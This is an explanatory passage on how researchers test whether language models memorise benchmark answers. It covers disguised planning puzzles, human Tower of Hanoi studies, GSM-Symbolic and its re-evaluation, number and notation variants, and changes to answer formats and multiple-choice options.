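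The base model that Qwen's developers turned into QwQ adapts in much the same way. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it the reasoning QwQ had written, its vectors converged only slightly more slowly. But the base model solved none of the disguised puzzles by itself. The adaptation therefore doesn't come from training in reasoning, and it isn't enough to solve the puzzles. A reasoning model's advantage seems to be that it writes a long text in which it can adapt, and can then use the adaptation.

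To test whether the adapted vectors help, the team injected them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, wherever the name of an action or fact appeared, they replaced its vector h with

⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the adapted vector from later in successful attempts, and rescaled the result to the original length. The model then continued as usual.

With the "attack" naming, accuracy rose by up to 11 points at the best layer. Averaged over 14 namings, the statistically significant gains were only 1.4 to 1.8 points. Vectors averaged across namings helped more than those from a single naming, as expected if the averaged vectors capture an action's role. But these results come from one-sided tests at several layers, each with weak evidence (p-values of 0.02 to 0.04), so some of the gains could be due to chance.

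Two of the control experiments also make the gains harder to interpret. Injecting random vectors at early layers raised accuracy, perhaps because it weakened the misleading meanings of the words. In a smaller experiment, the team gave each action another action's vector, for example using the vector for "stack" in place of the one for "pick up". At later layers, this helped about as much as the correct vectors from the same set of names.

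Removing the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than removing mismatched ones, which is somewhat better evidence that the model uses the adapted vectors. They probably contribute to the solutions, but the measured effect is small compared with the gap of more than 60 points between normal names and "attack".

### People also struggle with disguised puzzles

Psychologists studied disguised puzzles long before language models. They used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves three discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In the disguised versions, three monsters hold three globes. The monsters pass the globes to one another in the "move" version and change the globes' sizes in the "change" version. All the versions have the same structure, so each sequence of legal moves in one corresponds to a sequence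 in the others.

People took about twice as long on the change version as on the move version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tested more versions and found that the hardest took up to 16 times as long as the easiest, which was the original puzzle with discs and pegs. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, summarise these experiments and describe two phases in how people solved the puzzle. At first, they moved slowly, made mistakes and ended up as far from the goal as when they started. Then they solved it quickly, with almost no mistakes and at about the same speed in every version.

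Kotovsky and Kushmerick explain the slow phase by the limits of working memory. Until people know the rules well, remembering and applying them leaves too little working memory to plan even two moves ahead. The change version is especially demanding because solvers must imagine a globe at its new size before comparing it with another. The results of *Thinking With a Mouse*, another study of the puzzle, fit this explanation: participants solved the change version in half the time when they could manipulate it directly instead of using pencil and paper.

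QwQ's reasoning follows a similar pattern, exploring the separate actions at length before it builds a plan. This resemblance doesn't show that the causes are the same. The disguised problems given to people also change more than names. They make the rules harder to apply, so they are closer to the graph version of Blocksworld than to Mystery Blocksworld.

The human results show that a solver can be much slower on a disguised problem without having memorised the original. If there is a time limit, the slower solver can fail. Suppose someone needs 2 minutes to solve the Tower of Hanoi and 32 minutes to solve a monster version. With a 10-minute limit, they would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which looks like the result of a model that had only memorised the original.

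QwQ had to stop at about 24,600 tokens. On average, it wrote about 3,600 for a plain Blocksworld puzzle and 16,200 for the "attack" version, so with more room it might have solved some of the puzzles it failed. Raising the limit would show how many. Lack of room is a poor explanation for the older models' scores, however, because Llama 3.3 70B wrote only about 1,100 tokens on the disguised puzzles and then gave a wrong answer.

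The human experiments are also relevant to the four domains that Gemini didn't recognise. In *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000) had 37 people solve 12 problems in each of three versions of the Tower of Hanoi. Practice on any version made people faster on later ones, except on the original puzzle, which was already easy. Yet only two of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common. The benefit can take time to appear. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a move version didn't help with the first change problem, but it did by the third.

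People can thus apply a skill from one puzzle to another without noticing the resemblance. Gemini may have done the same in domains it never named, using methods learned from similar planning problems. Random strings remove the words that could trigger such a method, but they leave the problem's structure unchanged, so a method triggered by that structure will still work.

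## What happens when only the numbers change?

Changing the numbers keeps a problem's story, wording and method but usually changes its answer, so it tests more strictly than rewording or renaming whether a model has memorised the problem. But the model also has to do new arithmetic, which may be harder. Models usually lose more accuracy with new numbers than with new names, and researchers disagree mainly about how much of that loss is due to the arithmetic.

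### Names and numbers in GSM-Symbolic

The best-known results come from GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released in October 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They tested 25 models, from Google's Gemma 2B to OpenAI's o1-preview, on 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions. They grouped the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every question, so each model had 50 scores to compare with its score on the original questions.

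On average, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the variants, which had both new names and new numbers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Originals | Variants (average) | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 7.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 3.3 |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
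| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 0.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | −1.5 |

The scores also varied between sets. Gemma 2 9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Because the sets differ only in names and values, Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce a gap this large. If the model had a 79% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, compared with the actual figure of 3.

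Mirzadeh and colleagues reply in an appendix that this is the wrong standard. In their view, someone who understands a question should solve every renamed version of it, and someone who doesn't should solve none, so new names shouldn't cause any variation. They accept that people make slips, but expect these to be very rare on such simple sums. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved, so it didn't meet their standard. That makes it less reliable than a careful student, but doesn't show why it failed.

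To find out which change lowered the scores, the researchers also made variants that changed only the names (of people, places, foods and currencies) or only the numbers. The models' average scores stayed close to their original scores when only the names changed, but when only the numbers changed, the averages were lower and the scores more spread out. Changing both lowered the averages further for almost all models. Most of the drops in the table therefore seem to come from changing the numbers.

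### Do the models copy solution steps?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models match each question to similar ones in their training data and copy the solution steps, rather than reasoning logically. They also report that accuracy fell faster and faster as they added clauses to the questions, and that adding an irrelevant sentence lowered it a great deal.

The drop with new numbers only weakly supports the idea that models copy solution steps, because a model that copies steps can still put new numbers into them. Copying would explain the drop only if unfamiliar numbers also made it harder for the model to find the right steps. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The results with added clauses are ambiguous too, because the clauses lengthen the calculation and anyone would make more mistakes. Gemma 2 9B fell from 79% to 68% with one extra clause and 42% with two,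 but o1-preview, the strongest model, changed little, scoring 93%, 95% and 94%.

Harder arithmetic could also explain the drop, and Mirzadeh and colleagues checked for this. They extracted the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. They concluded that the models had little trouble with numbers of this size. But one solution can contain several equations. With four per solution, these rates would mean at least one false equation in 4.3% of solutions on GSM8K and 6.6% on GSM-Symbolic. The difference of 2.3 points is more than a quarter of the model's 7.9-point drop, so arithmetic errors probably explain part of the drop for this model, but not most of it.

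### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues reran the experiment with 20 of the 25 models, and some of the published figures now look wrong. In the GSM-Symbolic table, Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same score on the variants, 25.6%, and the same standard deviation, though they scored 50% and 33% on the original problems. In the rerun, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the original problems and 47.7% on the variants. The 24-point drop in the GSM-Symbolic table was probably a copying mistake.

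To judge the drops, they fitted a regression for each model. A regression of this kind estimates how the chance of a correct answer depends on chosen factors. Theirs gives each question template its own baseline, because some questions are easy in all their versions and others hard in all of them. If p is the chance of solving a question made from template t, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + u(t).

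V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, a is the general level of accuracy, and u(t) is the template's baseline. The main number is b, which measures how much harder the variants are than originals from the same template. If p is the chance of solving a problem, the odds are p / (1 − p). Phi-2's odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times its odds of solving the original. If it had an 80% chance of solving an original, its odds would be 4 to 1. Its odds on a variant would then be 0.92 to 1, a 48% chance.

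By this method, 8 of the 20 models had a significant drop. The test has only 100 original questions, so it can easily miss a drop of several points in the other 12. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for instance, lost 7.1 points, which was not significant. Of the 20 models, 19 did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This looks like a real effect, but memorisation isn't necessarily the cause. All the models answered the same questions, so if the original numbers happened to be unusually easy, every model would do worse on the variants.

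Testing many models also raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual threshold of 5%, one in 20 models would show a significant change by chance even if the variants made no difference. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value, the second smallest, rises from 0.013 to 0.25. After the correction, only Phi-2's drop remained significant. The correction is suited to identifying which models had a drop, but less so to testing whether models in general did, since the eight significant results before correction are far more than the one expected by chance.

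### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants contain larger numbers than the originals, so Długosz and colleagues included number size in their regression. They measured it by summing the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question. The original question about Sophie's toys contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, for a total of 5.1. A variant about Valeria's toys contains 71, 47, 30 and 238, for a total of 7.4. For Phi-2, each one-point increase in this total multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.76, so Valeria's larger numbers alone would cut the odds by almost half.

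When the regression included number size, four of the eight drops were no longer significant, but in two of these cases the estimate hardly changed. Gemma 2B's odds of a correct answer on the variants were 0.42 times those on the originals before the adjustment and 0.49 times after it, while the p-value rose from 0.030 to 0.081. The adjustment made the drop slightly smaller and less certain but left most of it unexplained. For Phi-3.5-mini, the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59, so larger numbers probably account for much of its drop.

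The team then changed the eight worked examples in the prompt to find out why individual models failed. One format listed the given quantities and the quantity to find before the solution. Another asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on the originals and then on the variants:

| Model | Usual prompt | Structured solution | Short program |
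|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% → 39.7% | 63.0% → 46.0% | 63.0% → 66.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% → 12.0% | 12.0% → 14.5% | 14.0% → 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% → 61.1% | 72.0% → 71.2% | 68.0% → 65.8% |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% → 75.1% | 78.0% → 77.7% | 75.0% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% → 47.4% | 16.0% → 13.2% | 48.0% → 55.1% |

Phi-2 is the clearest example of a drop caused mainly by arithmetic errors. Its 20-point drop disappeared when it wrote programs, so it usually chose the right calculations but got the sums wrong. Its drop was also the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the best-supported result in the re-evaluation is mainly about arithmetic.

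The other explanations are more tentative. Długosz and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2B has trouble remembering which number belongs to which object, because its drop disappeared when it listed these pairs before solving the problem. However, the drop disappeared largely because the model's score on the original problems fell. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the structured format, which they attribute to the difficulty of following an unfamiliar layout while solving the problem. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they found no explanation except copying patterns from the training data, since number size didn't account for the drops and other prompts removed them. They acknowledge that these two models may simply be sensitive to the prompt's format.

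The re-evaluation covers only older models with downloadable weights and 2 to 27 billion parameters. It weakens the case that GSM-Symbolic showed a general failure of reasoning, but it provides little evidence about stronger models.

### Wrong sums or wrong methods?

A single failed solution can contain both kinds of mistake. On the problem about Valeria's toys, Mistral 7B Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148, an arithmetic slip. It then subtracted the total of 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. It should have subtracted 148 from 238, which gives 90 bouncy balls.

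Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) counted the two kinds of mistake separately in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a Python program that followed the same steps. If the program gave the right answer, the model had used a valid method but had miscalculated or miscopied a number. If the program also gave a wrong answer, they counted a logical error. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

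They applied this method to 100 GSM8K questions at six levels of number size, from new numbers with as many digits as the old ones to numbers between 1 million and 10 million. In one original question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes each weekday and 8 on Saturday, each class has 15 students who pay $15 each, and the task is to work out how much she earns in a week. In a variant at the highest level, she teaches 3,124,213 classes each weekday and earns more than $20 billion a week.

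The method is the same at every level, yet eight of the nine models made more logical errors as the numbers grew. The rate of these errors rose between the lowest and highest levels by 14 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B, 10 for WizardMath 7B and about 4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It hardly changed for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test. Much of the increase came before the numbers reached 10,000. Shrestha and colleagues suggest this is because models train mostly on small numbers, so all larger ones are about equally unfamiliar. About 95% of the numbers in GSM8K are below 1,000.

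This is better evidence of dependence on familiar numbers than a fall in overall accuracy, because it excludes arithmetic slips, but it doesn't show that the models had memorised the questions. Long numbers take more work to copy and calculate with, which gives a weak model more chances to lose track of the method. An unrealistic quantity, such as three million dance classes a day, may also make a model less confident in its reading of the question.

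The lowest level is a fairer test of memorisation, because the numbers don't get longer. Compared with the originals, logical errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but only about 1 for Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o, and they fell by 2 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini. Shrestha and colleagues see possible contamination in some of the models. But with 100 originals, each point is a single question, and a number like 47 can be harder to work with than 20 even though both have two digits.

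Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, used far more variants. They made templates from 250 GSM8K training questions and generated 2,000 variants of each, half with numbers from 1 to 99 and half with numbers from 1 to 9,999. In one, a shopper buys x kilograms of apples at z dollars each and y packs of sugar that cost p dollars less, so the answer is xz + (z − p)y. Another language model replaced the numbers in each wrong solution with these variables. If the resulting formula was correct, they counted a calculation error, and otherwise a reasoning error. These are the average shares of all solutions for six models:

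| Questions | Calculation errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| New numbers from 1 to 99 | 17.9% | 14.1% |
| New numbers from 1 to 9,999 | 44.8% | 19.2% |

Most of the extra failures were calculation errors. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 97.2% on the originals to 52.1% with the larger numbers, but its reasoning errors rose only from 1.6% to 8.0%. Even this increase may be overstated, because the conversion to variables succeeded about 90% of the time, and a failed conversion can make a calculation error look like a reasoning error. If conversion failed on a tenth of the solutions with calculation errors, that would account for about half of the average increase in reasoning errors between the first and last rows.

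Yang and colleagues used training questions, which developers are allowed to train on. A model is more likely to have memorised these than test questions, so part of the drop may come from unusually high scores on the originals. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much contamination has raised test scores, but the division between arithmetic errors and wrong methods is still informative.

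### Competition problems with several sets of numbers

Grade-school questions are now too easy to reveal much about strong models, so Yao and colleagues built VAR-MATH from harder problems in the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. They wanted to test models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the correct answers. Other researchers had found that such training could raise benchmark scores even when the rewards were random or inverted, which made the gains look suspicious.

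One AMC problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The region is four diamonds, one in each quadrant, with a total area of 8. The template replaces every 1 with a, which makes the area 8a², so a model that only remembers the answer 8 will fail for any other value of a. But another problem asks for the angle between lines with slopes 2 and 1/3, which is 45 degrees, and its template changes the slopes without changing the angle. A model that only remembers that answer will still get it right.

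The team found numbers to vary in 86 of the 100 problems and posed up to five variants of each. They scored the results in two ways. Suppose a model solves the K variants of a problem with probabilities p₁ to p_K. The loose score is its average accuracy,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K,

and the strict score, a form of consistency, is its chance of solving them all,

p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K.

They collected several answers to each variant, then repeatedly drew one answer per variant at random. A model that always solves four of five variants and solves the fifth half the time has a loose score of 90% and a strict score of 50%.

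The table averages the results for five 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, and for four of the strongest models of mid-2025: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Seed-Thinking and o4-mini.

| Benchmark | Models | Originals | Variants (loose) | Variants (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 7B | 67.6% | 60.9% | 42.2% |
| AMC 2023 | Strongest | 100% | 99.0% | 95.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7B | 31.2% | 27.1% | 14.7% |
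| AIME 2024 | Strongest | 87.6% | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 7B | 17.7% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| AIME 2025 | Strongest | 84.8% | 78.3% | 64.6% |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the strict scores and report relative drops of 48%, 59% and 73% for the small models on the three benchmarks. These averages include the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't had the reinforcement learning. Without it, the drops are 39%, 57% and 67%. The loose scores, which are the fair comparison with a single attempt at each original, fell by only 10% to 14%, so most of the decline in the strict scores comes from requiring several correct answers in a row.

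The small models are unreliable, but the evidence that they learned the answers to these benchmarks in training is weaker than it appears from the headline figures, and it varies by model. On the AMC problems, Oat-Zero-7B lost 11 points in average accuracy and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B lost 2. The base model fell from 36.9% to 22.7%, so at least some of the apparent memorisation predates the reinforcement learning.

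The four strongest models lost about 4 points on average on AIME 2024 and 6.5 on AIME 2025. If they had relied on remembered answers, they would probably have lost more on the older exam, which had been public for longer. All four lost between 6 and 7 points on AIME 2025, or about two of the 30 problems. A few variants that are harder than their originals, or have wrong answer keys, could produce this pattern. The variants are few enough to be worth checking one by one.

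### The same questions in nine languages

More recent models appear in work by Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*. They made templates from 248 grade-school questions in nine languages: English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. Native speakers corrected the translated templates and supplied local names. For each kind of change, the team generated five variants per question. These are some of the average scores across the nine languages:

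| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 89.2% | 88.0% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.1% | 78.9% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 84.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 65.9% |

Changing the numbers lowered these models' scores by between 4 and 14 points, compared with about a point at most for changing the names. Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the 18 models tested, lost 4.0 points on average. Its score fell from 98.0% to 94.4% in English, but by only 0.3 points in Chinese. GPT-5, which isn't in the table, fell from 96.8% to 92.8% in English.

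Models with almost the same score on the English originals could differ greatly on the variants. Gemma 3 27B fell from 95.6% to 81.6%, while GPT-OSS 120B fell only from 96.4% to 93.5%. Size alone doesn't explain such differences. GPT-OSS 20B is smaller than Gemma 3 27B and started from the same 95.6%, but it fell only to 88.9%.

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the mistakes that two of the models made on questions with new numbers. GPT-5.4 found arithmetic errors in 10% to 16% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, depending on the language. Gemini's accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points in every language, so arithmetic errors could account for nearly all of the drop. The model presumably made some arithmetic errors on the original questions too, and without a count of those the comparison is only approximate.

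DeepSeek V3 differs in that its arithmetic error rate stayed between 2% and 6% in all nine languages, while its drop grew from 2.4 points in Chinese to 10.0 in Twi. GPT-5.4 classified 62% of DeepSeek's Twi answers as misunderstanding the language. Misunderstanding alone can't explain the drop, since the originals and variants have the same wording and should be equally hard to understand. The original numbers may help a model that only half understands the text, either because it recognises a well-known question by its numbers or because they hint at the right operation. If recognition is the cause, many of the wrong answers to the Twi variants should be the correct answers to the originals.

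### What the drops imply for frontier models

The frontier models in these tests usually lost between zero and seven points when the numbers changed. Xu and colleagues' results probably exaggerate the weakness of the models they tested, because they turned off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens. A model with less room to work is more likely to make a calculation error and less likely to catch it. Current models are stronger and normally have more room to reason, so their drops on grade-school questions are probably smaller still.

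Even the measured drops are too small for remembered answers to explain most of these models' success. If Gemini 3.0 Pro had been answering the originals mainly from memory, it could not have kept 86 of its 90 points when the answers changed. It may remember more answers than the drop suggests, because a model that knows the old answer and can also calculate the new one loses no points. Changing the numbers shows how far a model depends on remembered answers, but not whether it uses a general procedure or a solution template with slots for the numbers.

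## What happens when the answer must be a name instead of a number, or takes another form?

A tester can also keep a problem's numbers and ask for the answer in another form, such as a name, a different unit or a choice from a list. A model that has worked out the answer should be able to express it in any form it knows, whereas a remembered answer is specific text, such as "14". According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, memorisation typically works only when the surface form has changed little.

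Changing the form of the answer is an imperfect test of whether a model computed or remembered it, because the new form usually adds a step. A model can fail at that step after computing the original answer, or succeed after merely remembering it.

### Turning a number into a name

In the apple problem, Lena picked 14 apples. Suppose the question instead asks which chemical element has that number as its atomic number, or position in the periodic table. The solver still has to find Sam's 7 apples and Lena's 14, but must then identify element 14, silicon.

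A question can also require converting a name to a number. For example, to give the atomic number of the second most abundant element in the Earth's crust, the solver must first identify silicon and then look up its number, 14. Conversions in both directions use the same list, but a model may be better at one of them, since models sometimes recall a fact in only one direction.

A model that remembers the answer 14 can look up silicon too, so a correct reply doesn't rule out recall. Changing a number at the same time makes the replies easier to interpret. If Nora picked 9 apples, Lena picked 8, and element 8 is oxygen:

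| Reply | What would produce it |
|---|---|
| Oxygen | Working out 8 and converting it |
| 8 | Working out 8 and skipping the conversion |
| Silicon | Remembering 14 and converting it |
| 14 | Repeating the remembered answer |

With the original numbers, a reply of 14 could come from recall or from a correct calculation without the last step.

Converting the answer also lowers accuracy by itself. If a model solves 90% of the problems and gets 95% of the lookups right, and the two kinds of error are independent, it will answer about 86% of the converted questions correctly. A tester can check for this by testing the lookup alone.

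There is little direct evidence on such conversions. No widely used benchmark seems to turn the answers to standard mathematics problems into names. The closest results come from questions about general facts, which models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

### Two and three steps without writing

One of these questions is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-step question asks for the flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod.

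The design makes memorised answers unlikely. The facts in each question have little to do with each other, so few training texts would mention them together. Each type of question has many possible answers, so a model that always guessed the most common one would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids steps that are almost automatic, such as naming the 17th US president.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
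|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini and Opus scores come from prompts that ended with irrelevant text counting from 1 to 300, which gives a model more processing before it answers. Without the counting, Gemini scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. The test used a workaround and marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

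The models mostly got the separate facts right. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. It had difficulty combining the steps without writing them down.

On related questions, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse when the answer was an element's name instead of a number. Both correctly added uranium's atomic number to Leonhard Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead), Gemini was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 was never right. Across many questions of this kind, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the answer was a number and 7.3% when it was an element's name, while Gemini scored 89.0% and 36.0%.

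A likely cause of these large drops is that a model answering immediately must finish the sum in its earlier layers to leave enough layers for the lookup. The two sets of questions also use slightly different facts, but this is unlikely to explain drops of this size. Memorisation doesn't explain them either, because the models probably hadn't seen the sums before. Failing to convert a number into a name is therefore poor evidence that the model had memorised the number.

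Small models may have trouble with names even when they write out their steps. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K. Their final answer matched the last number in their written steps at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. When Liu kept the intermediate steps correct but replaced the final result with a wrong number, accuracy fell to between 1% and 8%.

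A model that copies the last number it wrote would tend to answer 14 when the question asks for the name of the element, silicon. Liu didn't test this, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more selective about what they copied.

### The same quantity in another notation

Some conversions only require writing the same quantity another way, without a list of names, but older models often failed even at these. In *NUMCoT*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked models to turn digits into number words and back, using numbers up to a trillion. ChatGPT got 98% and 100% right in English, but only 68% and 61% in Chinese. Telling it to think step by step lowered its accuracy at turning English words into digits from 100% to 68%, but raised its accuracy on unit conversions from 48% to 77%.

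*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested newer models on 3,600 simple problems generated by a program. Each problem had at least one variant that stated the same quantities in another notation but asked for the answer in the same unit. The table shows accuracy on the variants for three of the five systems. With the original notation, these three scored 99.5%, 99.6% and 96.9% across all the problems.

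| Change of notation | Example | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal and fraction | 0.5 and 1/2 | 92.8% | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| Scientific notation | 8,230 and 8.23 × 10³ | 90.2% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Percentage and decimal | 25% and 0.25 | 97.7% | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| Digits and words | 12 and twelve | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Units | 2 m and 200 cm | 99.7% | 97.1% | 69.9% |

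Each change applies to only some of the problems, so the rows aren't fully comparable. Mistral's 91.4% on percentages, for instance, is only 0.2 points below the 91.6% it scored on the original versions of those problems.

All five systems scored between 96.9% and 99.6% on the original notation, but they were less consistent across notations, solving every version of 84.8% to 98.1% of the problems. Mistral had the largest gap between the two measures, about 12 percentage points, and roughly two thirds of it came from changes of unit.

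Of Mistral's 301 mistakes with units, 265 were answers that differed from the correct one by an exact power of ten. For example, one problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

This looks like the copying that Liu found in much smaller models, although Atta-Duncan points out that the written output doesn't show what happened inside the model. Mistral may have failed partly because it hardly ever wrote out the conversion. It typically wrote about 11 tokens on a problem with changed units, while the Qwen models typically wrote 170 to 205 and got at least 99.7% right. The problems were new, so the drop can't come from losing memorised answers.

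The scores in the table come from a second round of grading. In the first, a strict parser made all five systems seem poor at scientific notation, with accuracy between 0.5% and 34.7% on those variants. The prompt hadn't specified a number format, but the parser accepted 1.494e4 and rejected 1.494 × 10⁴, the way people usually write it. When Atta-Duncan made the parser accept both, Mistral's score rose from 0.5% to 99.6%.

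With the corrected grading, the larger Qwen model still scored about ten points lower on questions in scientific notation, but most of its remaining failures were answers cut off at the 1,024-token limit. Of the answers it finished, 98.6% were correct. Changing only the notation of a question can therefore change the form and length of the answer, and both can affect the score.

### Open questions, options and true-or-false

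Changing the type of question can help researchers assess a model's calculation separately from its final choice. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, posed 300 GSM8K problems as open, multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also read the models' written reasoning and counted it as correct only if every step was right.

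In one multiple-choice version, all the numbers offered were wrong and the correct option was "Something else":

| Model | Open question: correct answer | "Something else" version: correct choice | "Something else" version: correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 97.7% | 92.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 19.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 2.0% | 54.0% |
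| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 5.3% | 42.0% |

GPT-3.5's final accuracy fell by 63 points although its reasoning was as good as before. When its result wasn't among the options, it often recalculated or picked the nearest number, and some of the wrong options were only 5% away from the right answer. Replacing "Something else" with "None of the above" almost doubled its score, to 32.3%. Anyone who looked only at the final choices could have concluded that GPT-3.5 couldn't do the arithmetic.

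GPT-4o often chose the right answer despite faulty reasoning. On 300 deduction problems from the bAbI benchmark, it correctly chose "Something else" 83.7% of the time, but its reasoning was right in only 41.8% of cases.

True-or-false questions had a similar problem. Gemma 7B was right 98% of the time when the correct answer to a GSM8K question was "true" and 10% when it was "false", as if it almost always answered "true". GPT-3.5 did better when the correct answer was "false" (97%) than when it was "true" (76%).

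Removing the options from a multiple-choice question leaves the correct answer unchanged, but the model has to produce it instead of recognising it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this to 2,576 medical exam questions and tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost about 24 to 40 percentage points. The two models with special medical training lost the most.

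These drops show that the options help a great deal, but they don't show that the models had memorised the questions. People, too, find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it, and options can contain clues such as their length. Without a list of options, a question about the best treatment may have several reasonable answers, but the grader accepts only those that match the published one.

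Nananukul and Kejriwal also showed each model only the options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Success suggests that the model may have seen the question before, though it could also have inferred the question from distinctive options. The models scored higher on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points with the options present and by 14.5 points without them. Removing the options therefore lowered accuracy less on the questions that seemed familiar. Familiarity may help a model recall the answer itself, which is still correct without the list, or the reconstructable questions may simply have been easier. Either way, removing the options is a poor way to remove the benefit of memory.

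### "None of the other answers"

A tester can replace the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) proposed this as a general way to distinguish reasoning from memorisation, since a model can no longer match the question to a remembered answer and has to reject every other option.

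They applied it to MMLU and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. These are the results for MMLU in English:

| Model | Original | Altered | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 86% |

Sánchez Salido and colleagues interpret the largest drops as a sign that a model relies almost entirely on memory. But GPT-3.5 scored far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. The researchers suggest that models learn during training that such options are rarely correct. The score therefore reflects both what a model knows and how readily it chooses this option. Song and colleagues' results show that GPT-3.5 often rejected the option even after working out the right number.

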